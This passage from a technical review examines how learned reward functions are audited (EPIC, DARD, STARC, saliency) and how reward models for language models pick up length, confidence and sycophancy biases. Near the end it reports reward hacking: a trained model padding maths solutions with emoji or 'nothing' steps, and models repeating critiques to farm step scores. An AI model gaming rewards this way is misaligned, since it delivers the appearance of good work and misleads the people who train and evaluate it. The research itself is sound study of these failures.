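| Reward, S to M | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Reward, M to S | 0 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Reward, M to G | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Canonical form, S to M | −0.23 | −0.23 | 0.17 |
| Canonical form, M to S | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| Canonical form, M to G | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Distance from true reward, no canonical form | 0 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
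| EPIC distance from true reward | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |

For example, under the shaped reward, the average reward for a random move is 0.57 from G, −0.097 from M and 0.159 overall. The canonical reward for moving from M to G is therefore 0 + 0.9 × 0.57 + 0.097 − 0.9 × 0.159 ≈ 0.47, the same as for the true reward.

EPIC also distinguishes a value used as a potential from the same value used as a reward. If the agent receives the optimal value of each state it enters as its reward, the EPIC distance from the true reward is almost exactly 1. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the fact that when a reward depends only on the next state, its canonical form is the same reward minus a constant. Such a reward does not subtract the value of the state the agent leaves, so EPIC has no shaping to cancel.

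Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where a simulated point has to get around a wall. A reward learned from simulated comparisons had an EPIC distance of 0.06 to 0.10 from the true reward, depending on the coverage distribution. Agents trained on it scored −5.6, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. Two rewards learned from demonstrations using Fu and colleagues' method had distances of 0.40 to 0.93, and agents trained on them scored about −27 and −31.

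They also proved an upper limit on regret that shrinks to zero as the EPIC distance does, but the limit is very loose. In the three-state example, if the zero-reward steps after the run ends count as a fourth move and all four moves have equal coverage, the limit is at least 320 times the EPIC distance. No policy in that example can lose more than 0.9, so the limit is informative only for distances below about 0.003.

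### Moves that cannot happen

EPIC deliberately includes impossible moves, because a move that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another. But a learned model wasn't trained on such moves, so its scores for them may be meaningless. Suppose a model matches the true reward in the three-state example except that it scores the impossible jump from S to G as 5 instead of 1. Its EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.58, which is larger than the distance for the bonus that makes the agent loop, even though the error can't affect any agent in that environment.

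Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replaced the random next states with ones drawn from a model of the environment. They call the result DARD, for Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance. Its transformation is

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

where S′ is a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. The last term still pairs states that may not be connected, but they are usually close together.

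Wulfe and colleagues fitted a model directly to a shaped version of the true reward in a task where an agent dodges bouncing balls. Agents trained on this model did better than agents trained on the true reward. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.69, almost as large as that of an unrelated reward, while its DARD distance was 0.03. In a robot-arm task, EPIC ranked a model learned from comparisons above one fitted directly to the reward, though agents trained on the first scored 33 and agents trained on the second scored 82. DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances of 0.064 and 0.050 were close given the gap in performance. Wulfe and colleagues also warn that DARD picks up noise when all nearby moves have nearly the same reward, as often happens in robotics with short time steps.

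A more basic objection, from Skalse and colleagues, is that DARD's transformed reward may rank policies differently from the original, even though the transformation gives the same result for rewards that differ only by shaping. Wulfe and colleagues also did not prove a bound on regret. Jenner and colleagues choose, from all the potential-shaped versions of a reward, the one with the smallest sum of squares over the possible transitions. This avoids the problems that EPIC and DARD have with impossible transitions.

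### Measuring the effect on policies

The distances in *STARC*, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, aim to measure how differently two rewards rank policies in a particular environment. The calculation has three steps:

1. Convert each reward to a form that removes both potential-based shaping and redistribution over next states.
2. Divide the result by its size, so that scale doesn't matter.
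3. Measure the distance between the two results.

One way to do the first step is to pick any fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and calculate

E[R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′) − V^π(s)]

where V^π is the value under π and the average covers the states the action can lead to. This is the advantage of the action relative to π. The auditor doesn't recover an unshaped reward, but shapes both rewards in the same way before comparing them.

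A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Suppose the learned reward R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Writing J₁ for the expected return under the true reward R₁, Skalse and colleagues proved that

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

where U is a constant for the environment and d is the STARC distance. They also proved a matching lower limit: for some pair of policies, the loss is at least a fixed multiple of the distance. EPIC's limit instead depends on the size of the reward, which can be huge even when policies hardly differ in return. For example, heavy shaping enlarges the reward without changing what an agent can gain or lose.

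The next table compares the methods in the three-state example, using a version of STARC that runs from 0 to 1.

| Learned reward | No canonical form | EPIC | STARC | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped with optimal values | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | Finish |
| Bonus of 0.2 for entering M | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0 | Finish |
| Bonus of 0.6 for entering M | 0.31 | 0.44 | 1 | Loop forever |
| Value of the next state as reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | Loop forever |

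EPIC and STARC give different distances for the bonus of 0.2 because EPIC covers any environment and STARC covers only this one. Here the bonus has the same effect as dividing the true reward by 19 and adding potential-based shaping, so the ranking of policies is unchanged. Even a STARC distance of 0 doesn't make the reward safe to train on, because an agent that stops slightly short of the optimum may still loop under this bonus.

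Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the STARC equivalent. Distance estimates were much less reliable in a simulated robot-arm task with continuous movement. A randomly shaped copy of the true reward should have been at distance 0, but sampling noise raised the estimate to 0.90. A reward with a second, false target was at 1.26, and the negative of the true reward was at 1.71. These estimates rank the three rewards correctly, but an auditor who saw only the 0.90 couldn't tell harmless shaping from a serious error.

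Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that STARC needs value functions, which can take almost as much computation as a new policy. They also show why EPIC and DARD struggle with limited data. A grid of 100 cells has at least 10,000 transitions (combinations of start, action and destination), but an agent that moves one cell at a time can experience fewer than 400 of them. Their alternative, SRRD, adds more averages to the canonical form so that it depends less on the missing transitions. In their experiments, SRRD gave a higher similarity for rewards from the same agent, and a lower one for rewards from different agents, than the earlier distances did.

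### Audits without the true reward

Outside benchmarks, the true reward is usually unavailable for comparison with the learned model. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends distance measures for datasets that contain the true reward. Without it, an auditor has to examine the model itself.

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency maps, which show how much the predicted reward changes when each part of the input changes. They trained a reward model on a small grid where the goal appeared in one of two corners and the agent earned a reward of 1 for covering it. The model saw an image of the grid before and after each move. Predicting the reward correctly requires both images, because the agent hides the goal when it moves onto it. The saliency maps showed that the model depended almost entirely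 on the image after the move.

The researchers guessed that the model was giving a reward of 1 whenever no goal was visible, and tested this with hand-edited images. With the goal deleted, the model gave about 1, although the agent hadn't reached the goal. With a goal in each corner and the agent covering one of them, it gave about 0. With many goals on the grid, it gave a large negative reward.

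The reward model was wrong, but agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even on a grid with two goals. On that grid, the model gave a reward of about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less for every other move, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Michaud and colleagues point out that the model would fail badly if the grid contained an object that deleted the goals.

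They found a similar shortcut in Seaquest, where the reward model relied mainly on the score display. The display changes at the moment the player scores, so the model could detect points from the display alone. In Breakout, the display changes one step after the player scores, and the model relied on the ball instead. Hiding the score made the Seaquest model's output much noisier, but an agent trained on that output still scored 540, compared with 934 for an agent trained on the true reward.

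Saliency maps raise many false alarms because they flag every change in the reward, including changes that don't affect the best policy. They could still help with accidental shaping by revealing when a model ignores the state before a move and so can't subtract that state's value. If the model depends on the states both before and after the move, its shaping may be harmless, but that dependence isn't enough to prove it.

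Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, try to remove the shaping before anyone looks. Their method searches for the potential Φ that makes

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

as simple as possible. They measured simplicity in two ways: by how close the rewards were to zero on average, and by how little they changed from one step to the next. On a 10-by-10 grid, they hid a single reward at the goal under shaping based on distance, misleading shaping and random shaping. The search recovered something close to the original each time.

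Preprocessing worked less well on learned rewards. Rewards fitted to simulated comparisons on the same grid still looked very noisy afterwards, and those learned from demonstrations were further from the true reward. Jenner and Gleave conclude that the models hadn't learned "just a complex but validly shaped version" of the true reward.

Their Mountain Car test comes closest to accidental shaping. To simulate raters who reward progress, they added shaping based on the optimal values to the true reward. The search made the reward learned from these simulated raters much simpler, which suggests that much of what it removed was shaping, but noise remained. The same search recovered simple, noise-free rewards from shaped copies of the true reward, so the leftover noise probably reflects errors in the learned reward rather than a failure of the search. Some of that noise may still be harmless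 in Mountain Car, because the search removes only changes that are safe in every environment.

The simplest equivalent reward isn't always the one people intended. In the three-state example, the true reward has a total size of 1 over the three possible moves, while the optimal advantage totals 0.19. A search for small rewards would therefore return the advantage, which penalizes turning back and gives nothing for reaching the goal. The problem is worse if the auditor uses only recordings of perfect behaviour, since shaping with the optimal values can then reduce every recorded reward to 0. Jenner and Gleave's grid experiments counted all moves equally, including the many wrong ones, which probably made the goal easier to see.

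An auditor can also check small parts of a reward. Jenner and colleagues compare pairs of two-step routes with the same start and end, such as going up and then right or right and then up. Potential-based shaping adds the same amount to both routes. If the true reward is the same for both, the learned reward should be too, and any difference is an error that can't come from shaping. The auditor only has to judge two short routes and doesn't need to know the whole true reward. But some environments have too few such pairs. The three-state example has none, so even the looping bonus would pass this check.

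*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) checks whether a reward ranks behaviours in the same order as a person does. In runs that never end, potential-based shaping doesn't change the reward's ranking if all the behaviours have the same distribution of starting states. Otherwise, an auditor may mistake harmless shaping for an error.

### What an audit has to hold fixed

An audit has to use the same discount factor the agent will use. In the earlier example, undiscounted shaping with Φ(M) = 3 makes an agent with γ = 0.9 loop forever. The EPIC distance is 0 when computed with γ = 1, but 0.22 when computed with γ = 0.9.

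The audit also has to treat the end of a run the same way training does. EPIC ignores a constant added to every reward, which is correct only if runs never end. In the earlier example, a constant of 0.12 per step kept the agent away from the goal. EPIC gives a distance of 0 for that constant if the coverage includes only the three moves before the run ends, and only 0.08 if it also includes the zero-reward steps afterwards, while the STARC distance is 1.

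The effect of a reward error can depend on the environment. Gleave and colleagues compared two grid rewards, one for following a path and one for avoiding a cliff. Both have the same best policy if the agent always moves as intended. If the agent may slip, the best policy under the cliff reward is to detour along the top row. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, although watching agents on the non-slippery grid would reveal no difference.

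An audit can miss a flaw in a reward if its test data rarely includes the places where the reward is wrong. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that is correct except near one rarely visited place, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's moves and 0.017 on random moves. On both, it was closer to the true reward than a good reward learned from comparisons was. On a mixture of expert and random moves, Mirage's distance rose to 0.40. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30, while agents trained on the true reward scored −5. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering a wide range of plausible moves, but an auditor who doesn't know where an optimizer will go can't be sure that any range is wide enough.

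Equivalent rewards can still produce different agents. Jenner and Gleave warn that a policy trained on the original reward may differ from one trained on the simplified version shown to the auditor. In Wulfe and colleagues' bouncing-ball task, agents scored 9.6 when trained with the true reward and 12.0 with a shaped version at distance 0 from it. An auditor who wants to predict what a particular agent will learn therefore has to keep the shaping in place and use the same training method as that agent.

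These tests suggest that shaping mainly hides errors from audits that don't account for it. An auditor who has the true reward and adequate coverage can remove the shaping and expose any remaining errors. Without the true reward, removing the shaping makes some errors easier to see, but the simplified reward could still describe the wrong goal.

Even a benchmark's own reward may be a poor standard for judging other rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) applies EPIC to rewards that language models write as code, where any shaping is deliberate rather than accidental. On ten robot-arm tasks, these rewards had EPIC distances of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But the distances barely correlated with the trained agents' scores, with rank correlations of −0.08 on those tasks and 0.08 on four other control tasks. The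 comparison used only transitions from competent policies, so it could have missed errors elsewhere.

The benchmark rewards also had flaws. In two tasks where a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, nine trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the study's two raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted robot earned a comparable reward by hopping backwards. A learned reward at distance 0 from such a benchmark would have the same fault.

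## Language models scored on whole responses

Developers who train a chatbot on human preferences usually treat each prompt as a separate task and the whole response as a single action. The task ends as soon as the reward model scores the response. The chatbot can't move back and forth between states or stay in a promising one, so it can't get stuck in the ways that robots and game-playing agents did. But almost no shaping is harmless in this setting.

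### One decision, one score

Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. When the whole response is a single decision, s is the prompt x and s′ is the end of the run, where the potential has to be zero. That leaves −Φ(x), which is the same for every response to the prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) likewise states that potential-based shaping in this setting is exactly a shift that depends only on the prompt. A bonus for length, flattery or bullet points differs between responses to the same prompt, so it cannot be potential-based, whether it came from raters' expectations, a coincidence in the data or an engineer.

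Most training also penalizes the language model for moving away from a reference model, usually its own earlier version. Under this penalty, the best policy gives response y the probability

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β)

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and β is the strength of the penalty. Say a user asks when a bridge opened, and the reference model is equally likely to write a one-line answer with a true reward of 1 or a padded answer with a true reward of 0.8. The table uses β = 0.2.

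| Added reward | One-line answer | Padded answer | Chance of the one-line answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.8 | 73% |
| 5 for any response to this prompt | 6 | 5.8 | 73% |
| 0.1 for padding | 1 | 0.9 | 62% |
| 0.3 for padding | 1 | 1.1 | 38% |

The bonus of 0.1 doesn't change which answer is best, but the trained model still pads its answers more often. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, which was safe for the agents in earlier sections, also changes the model's behaviour. Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β and raises the chance of the one-line answer to 88%.

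Raters nearly always compare responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores. A reward model could therefore score all answers to cooking questions around 8 and all answers to tax questions around −3, and no number of such comparisons would reveal it. The constant added to each prompt's scores is the undetermined c(s) from the theory of expected future reward.

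The constant does no harm if training also compares responses within a prompt. In the formula above, it multiplies every response's probability by the same factor, and scaling the probabilities to add up to 1 removes that factor. Many training algorithms also remove the constant themselves. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), for example, the model writes five responses to each question, and training uses each response's reward minus the average reward of the five. Rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 then have the same effect as rewards of 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15. *MMR1* (2025) notes that subtracting any number that depends only on the prompt leaves the average update unchanged.

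### Conversations with many turns

In a conversation, each reply affects what the user writes next, and the conversation so far is the prompt for the next reply. A model trained on the sum of its scores over several turns can therefore raise that sum by steering the conversation toward prompts with higher constants.

A reward model might happen to score every reply 3 points higher when the user is upset. If a calm student asks for help with an essay, a helpful reply scores 1 and keeps the student calm. The best reply to their next message also scores 1, for a total of 2. A discouraging reply scores 0 but upsets the student, so the best reply to their next message scores 4, for a total of 4. A model trained on one reply at a time would therefore help the student, but one trained on the total would discourage them. Adding the same constant to every score would also affect a model trained on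 the total, because it would favour longer conversations if positive and shorter ones if negative.

Developers have mostly avoided this problem by ignoring later turns. Knox and colleagues point out that the methods behind ChatGPT and Sparrow, a dialogue system from DeepMind, count only the score of the current reply, which amounts to setting γ to 0. They call this decision unexplained, because rewards are normally meant to add up over a task. Developers can't use the comparisons to choose γ, because each clip contains only one reply and there is nothing to discount.

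Knox and colleagues offer another interpretation that requires no change to the code. If raters choose by regret, the score already approximates the optimal advantage, so picking the highest-scoring reply is right whatever γ is. For example, a rater who judges by regret would give a clarifying question the top score if asking is the best thing to do, even though the question gives the user nothing yet. A rater who counted only the immediate benefit would mark it down. Under this interpretation, scores can safely include expected future reward because the model never adds them together.

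This assumes that raters can predict how the user will react and what the best continuation would be. If they wrongly expect a confident answer to settle the matter, the score includes that mistake. The usual data is a poor test of the assumption because two replies to the same prompt start from the same state. The evidence for regret also comes from the delivery game, not from text.

When developers train the model on whole conversations, the interpretation also no longer prevents the arbitrary bias toward or against stopping that appeared in the small grids. Knox and colleagues suggest learning a true reward under the regret model instead, but the known method requires approximating the optimal advantage again at every training step, which is difficult for a task this complex.

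### Length, confidence and agreement

Raters may like long answers because they are often thorough, and the reward model may then reward length itself rather than thoroughness. Or raters may not care about length, but the answers they preferred happened to be longer. The resulting length bonus affects training the same way in both cases. Adding comparisons between short good answers and long bad ones would correct a coincidental link between length and quality, but not a preference for length that raters apply consistently.

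In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four close to the best available and one older. For school maths problems, they generated a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184) and a padded correct answer (477). A reward model without a length bias should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or padded.

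The older model did no better than chance with concise answers but usually chose the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. The older model's bias could have come from raters who took length as a sign of effort or from a coincidence in its data, but the newer models' bias probably came from neither.

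Fein and colleagues then added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, which lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was stated with doubt. The more likely explanation here seems to be that the models reward confidence as an end in itself, because people often take confidence as a sign of knowledge and are often right.

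To test for agreement, they had the user suggest an answer, using only questions that each reward model got right without a suggestion.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

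The researchers couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. This would make sense if the models treat the user's suggestion as evidence about the answer, which it often is. But the models could have learned to do this from raters who like agreement or from data in which users were usually right.

A reward model can also reward agreement when its designers have said they don't want it to. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma chose between responses, guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The reward model fitted to those choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. No human rater made these choices, although Gemma may have learned to favor sycophancy from people.

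A bias toward particular writing styles is more plausibly a coincidence. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 responses and measured how much more probable each was under one language model than under a panel of others. This measure correlated with the reward for every reward model. The correlation was about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Raters can't see how probable a sentence is under a language model such as Qwen, though they may like other features of the model's writing. The reward models also favoured options in certain positions in a list, though nobody values an option for its position.

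Comparing the reward model with people on the same pairs separates the two explanations more directly. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test set for this, Arena-StyleConflict, made of pairs in which people clearly preferred the less polished answer. If a reward model scores the more polished answer higher, it gives style more weight than those people did.

### Values inherited from pretraining

Some biases come from pretraining rather than from the preference data. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score one-word answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

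Given a request for something good, reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. The underlying language models already differed in the same way before reward training.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical comparisons, changing only the starting language model. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. In runs with a different dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove the difference between Llama and Gemma, and that many didn't close the gap between either of them and Qwen. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team's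 method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

Because both models learned from the same comparisons, neither the raters' values nor coincidences in the data can explain the difference. Preference data probably provides little information about one-word answers to such questions, so the scores stay close to those set by the original network. The resulting bias differs between answers to the same prompt, so unlike a prompt constant, it affects training. Its effect on longer responses is less clear.

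### Benchmarks and repairs

Newer benchmarks are harder and test more directly for superficial preferences. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 1,865 cases, most with one good response and three worse ones, so random guessing scores 25% on those. *BiasReducer* also uses RM-Bench-Hard, where the better answer has the plainer style, and seven parts of JudgeBiasBench that cover features such as length, assertiveness and sycophancy.

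A good benchmark score is still a weak guide to what a language model will learn from a reward model. RewardBench 2 scores correlated highly with later performance in its own tests, but *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, found much weaker correlations. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.37 with their ranking after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for the two alternatives it tested.

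Lamparth and colleagues proved that a better fixed test set alone can't solve this problem. Suppose a developer removes a reward model's bias toward length. The repair may succeed, or training may push the language model toward some other feature that the reward model overvalues. No score calculated on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish these outcomes, even if the auditor knows the true reward. This includes EPIC and similar distances when calculated on such a set. In the proof, the researchers keep the reward, the repair and the test set the same and change only the reference model, which changes the responses that training favours. The proof establishes that such cases exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

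Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty on response length, using four runs for each of three penalty strengths. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed close to their starting values, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, which already lowers the scores that reward models give. Some of the accuracy loss may simply come from shorter answers leaving less room to work out the facts.

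Prompt constants can make a failed correction for length bias look successful. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that subtracts a fitted length trend from a reward model's scores. Across all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, all four of the newer reward models penalized length after the correction, and in three of them length mattered more than it had before. The pooled figure includes differences between prompts, which don't affect training that compares answers to the same prompt.

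*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) avoids this by subtracting the average for each prompt and training step before relating reward to length. But on responses written before reinforcement learning, one learned reward and the stand-in for the true reward increased with length at almost the same rate, so a correction fitted to those responses would miss the excess reward that the model later gained through length.

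Fein and colleagues propose correcting for length inside the reward model. They average its internal activations for padded answers and for concise ones, take the difference as the direction that represents length, and remove the component along that direction before the model calculates a score. On new prompts with 64 candidate answers each, the average within-prompt correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8% when they used the corrected models to pick answers to maths problems, but fell from 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2.

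The same method shows why features that signal quality are difficult to remove. In one reward model, removing the directions for stated confidence raised the correlation between the confidence level the model favoured and the correctness of the answers from 0.18 to 0.39. A second model already used stated confidence fairly sensibly, so removing the directions lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, although a weaker correction avoided this drop.

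Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published studies of bias repairs and found that none had checked the trained language model for new biases thoroughly enough to show that the repair had worked. They recommend using the repaired reward to train a model or select responses, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

In small grids, potential-based shaping could speed up learning without changing the best policy. When a whole response is treated as a single decision, it can't do this if training subtracts the average reward for each prompt, because the subtraction removes the shaping. Any added reward that speeds up learning must then change the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, which will usually also change what the model ends up learning.

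*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how those differences affect learning speed. It defines reward variance as the variance of scores among responses the language model is likely to write to a prompt. A reward model can rank every response correctly and still have low reward variance. For example, it might give 0.50 and 0.51 to the two answers the language model usually writes, and use the rest of the scale for answers the language model almost never writes.

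They proved that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance. If two equally likely answers score 0.50 and 0.51, the variance is 10,000 times smaller than if they score 0 and 1, so the guaranteed minimum training time is about 22 times as long, all else equal.

The researchers used a strong existing reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on each of seven rewards: the stand-in, five learned approximations of it, and a version that kept its exact ranking but compressed the differences. The table shows four of the seven. Accuracy is the share of pairs of the language model's own responses that each reward ranked correctly.

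| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the language model's own responses | 0.630 | 66% |
| Learned only from an existing set of responses | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with compressed differences | 0.111 | 100% |

The model learned much more slowly from the compressed reward than from less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, a learned reward worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner than those from the true reward, and sometimes reversed as the model began to exploit errors. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy, and 0.94 with an average of variance and overall accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of rewards, one of which the researchers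 had designed to slow learning.

The same reward model can also suit one language model and not another, because the variance in scores depends on which responses the language model tends to write. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes one way to deal with low variance, which is to choose prompts where the scores differ more. Another way is to divide the scores for each prompt by their spread, but this can turn a meaningless difference of 0.01 into a strong training signal. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) attributes reward hacking in image generators to this amplification, with scores that kept rising while the images got worse.

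High variance doesn't guarantee fast progress toward the best answer either. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a mediocre answer can slow learning if the model already gives it often. In the paper's simplest case, training raises an answer's log-odds score at a rate equal to the answer's probability times how far its reward exceeds the current average.

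Suppose a model gives a poor answer (reward 0) 49% of the time, a mediocre answer (reward 0.6) 50% of the time, and an excellent answer (reward 1) 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.31, so the mediocre answer's score initially rises at a rate of 0.145 and the excellent answer's at 0.007. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of 0, that answer's score falls and only the excellent answer's rises. Shang and colleagues call this a beneficial error and proved that, without the error, learning can stall near the mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time.

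They used this analysis to weight a reward model's ranking mistakes by how much harm each would do in training. The weighted measures usually predicted the trained language model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes weak. They also found that partial credit, one of the most natural forms of shaping, can slow learning when a model is much more likely to write partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

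## Language models scored step by step

A chatbot that gets one score for a whole response can't collect reward by looping. Looping becomes a risk again when a process reward model scores each step of the chatbot's reasoning, because the rewards add up, as they did for the robot. The state is then the problem and the steps written so far, and the action is the next step.

### What a step score measures

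The training labels for such a model can come from people. For PRM800K, a widely used dataset, annotators judged whether each step of a maths solution was correct. Human labelling is expensive, so many developers generate the labels automatically. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, had a language model complete each partial solution eight times and labelled the latest step correct if any completion reached the right answer.

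Such a label records whether success is still possible, not whether the step is right. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, point out that scores learned from automatic labels are estimates of future success, much like value functions. The eight-attempt rule also raises the scores. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of eight succeeds 57% of the time, and if each has a 30% chance, at least one succeeds 94% of the time.

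Suppose the three steps of a solution score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Adding these scores as rewards gives 1.8. Now suppose the model inserts five steps that restate what it has already found. Its chance of success stays at 0.7, so each new step scores 0.7 and the five together add 3.5 to the total. The table compares some ways of combining the scores, assuming the chance of success was 0.4 before the first step.

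| Reward for the solution | Three steps | With five padding steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| Average score | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Sum of the changes in score | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Lowest score | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the changes in score between steps have the form of potential-based shaping, and they are guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged only if the potential is zero at the end. Here the last score of 0.7 remains in the total, so a model could gain reward by finishing on a step that the scorer overrates.

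*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) builds a reward for good thinking in the potential form, with a potential of zero for the bare question, and finds that the total reduces to the score of the finished response. If the potential at the end had also been zero, the total would have been zero. Instead, the total is an ordinary bonus for the whole response. If the bonus is always smaller than the reward for a correct answer, correct responses still score higher than wrong ones, but the bonus can change which correct response scores highest.

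### Padding and repetition

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on maths problems with a reward for correct final answers. Adding the sum of the step scores to this reward made the model write longer solutions with many more steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with sensible steps that scored above 0.9, then wrote steps consisting of an emoji or a single word such as "nothing".

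The scorer gave these steps only 0.12 to 0.20, but a model can increase its total reward by repeating any step that scores above zero. A correct answer added 5 to the reward in the main experiments, so 25 to 42 such steps would add as much. The solution in the example received a total of 146.42.

Other researchers have since seen the same behaviour. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that writes critiques earned a process reward for matching human critiques. Late in training it repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the judge to check for repeated arguments first. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) warns that models "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps, and subtracts 0.3 when a response repeats itself without reaching the exact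 answer. Both fixes depend on the judge recognizing the repetition.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists process reward models as harder to hack than models that score only the final answer, and describes them as a direct application of potential-based shaping. That description fits only if training rewards each step by the change in score and meets the shaping theorem's other conditions.

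### Differences, clipping and minimums

Gao and colleagues proposed two fixes. The first, Delta, rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets zero. For scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the rewards are −0.1, 0.6 and 0. They add up to 0.5, the score of the first step, and padding doesn't change that total.

This method subtracts the next step's score from a step's own score, so a better next step means less reward. Training credits a step with its own reward and all later ones, so from any step except the last, the differences add up to that step's own score. This has the same effect as giving the step scores a discount factor of 0 while still counting the final answer in full. Like the greedy agent in the small grids, the model is trained to choose a next step with a high value, without adding values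 together.

The second repair, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.7, the same three steps receive −0.2, −0.1 and 0, and a padding step scored 0.7 receives 0. With a threshold of 0.8, each padding step receives −0.1. Since clipped rewards are never positive, they give the model some incentive to write fewer steps, including useful ones.

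The table gives accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. "Greedy" means the model always outputs the most probable next token, and "sampled" means it draws each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns.

| Training reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Plus summed step scores | 11.16% | 14.68% |
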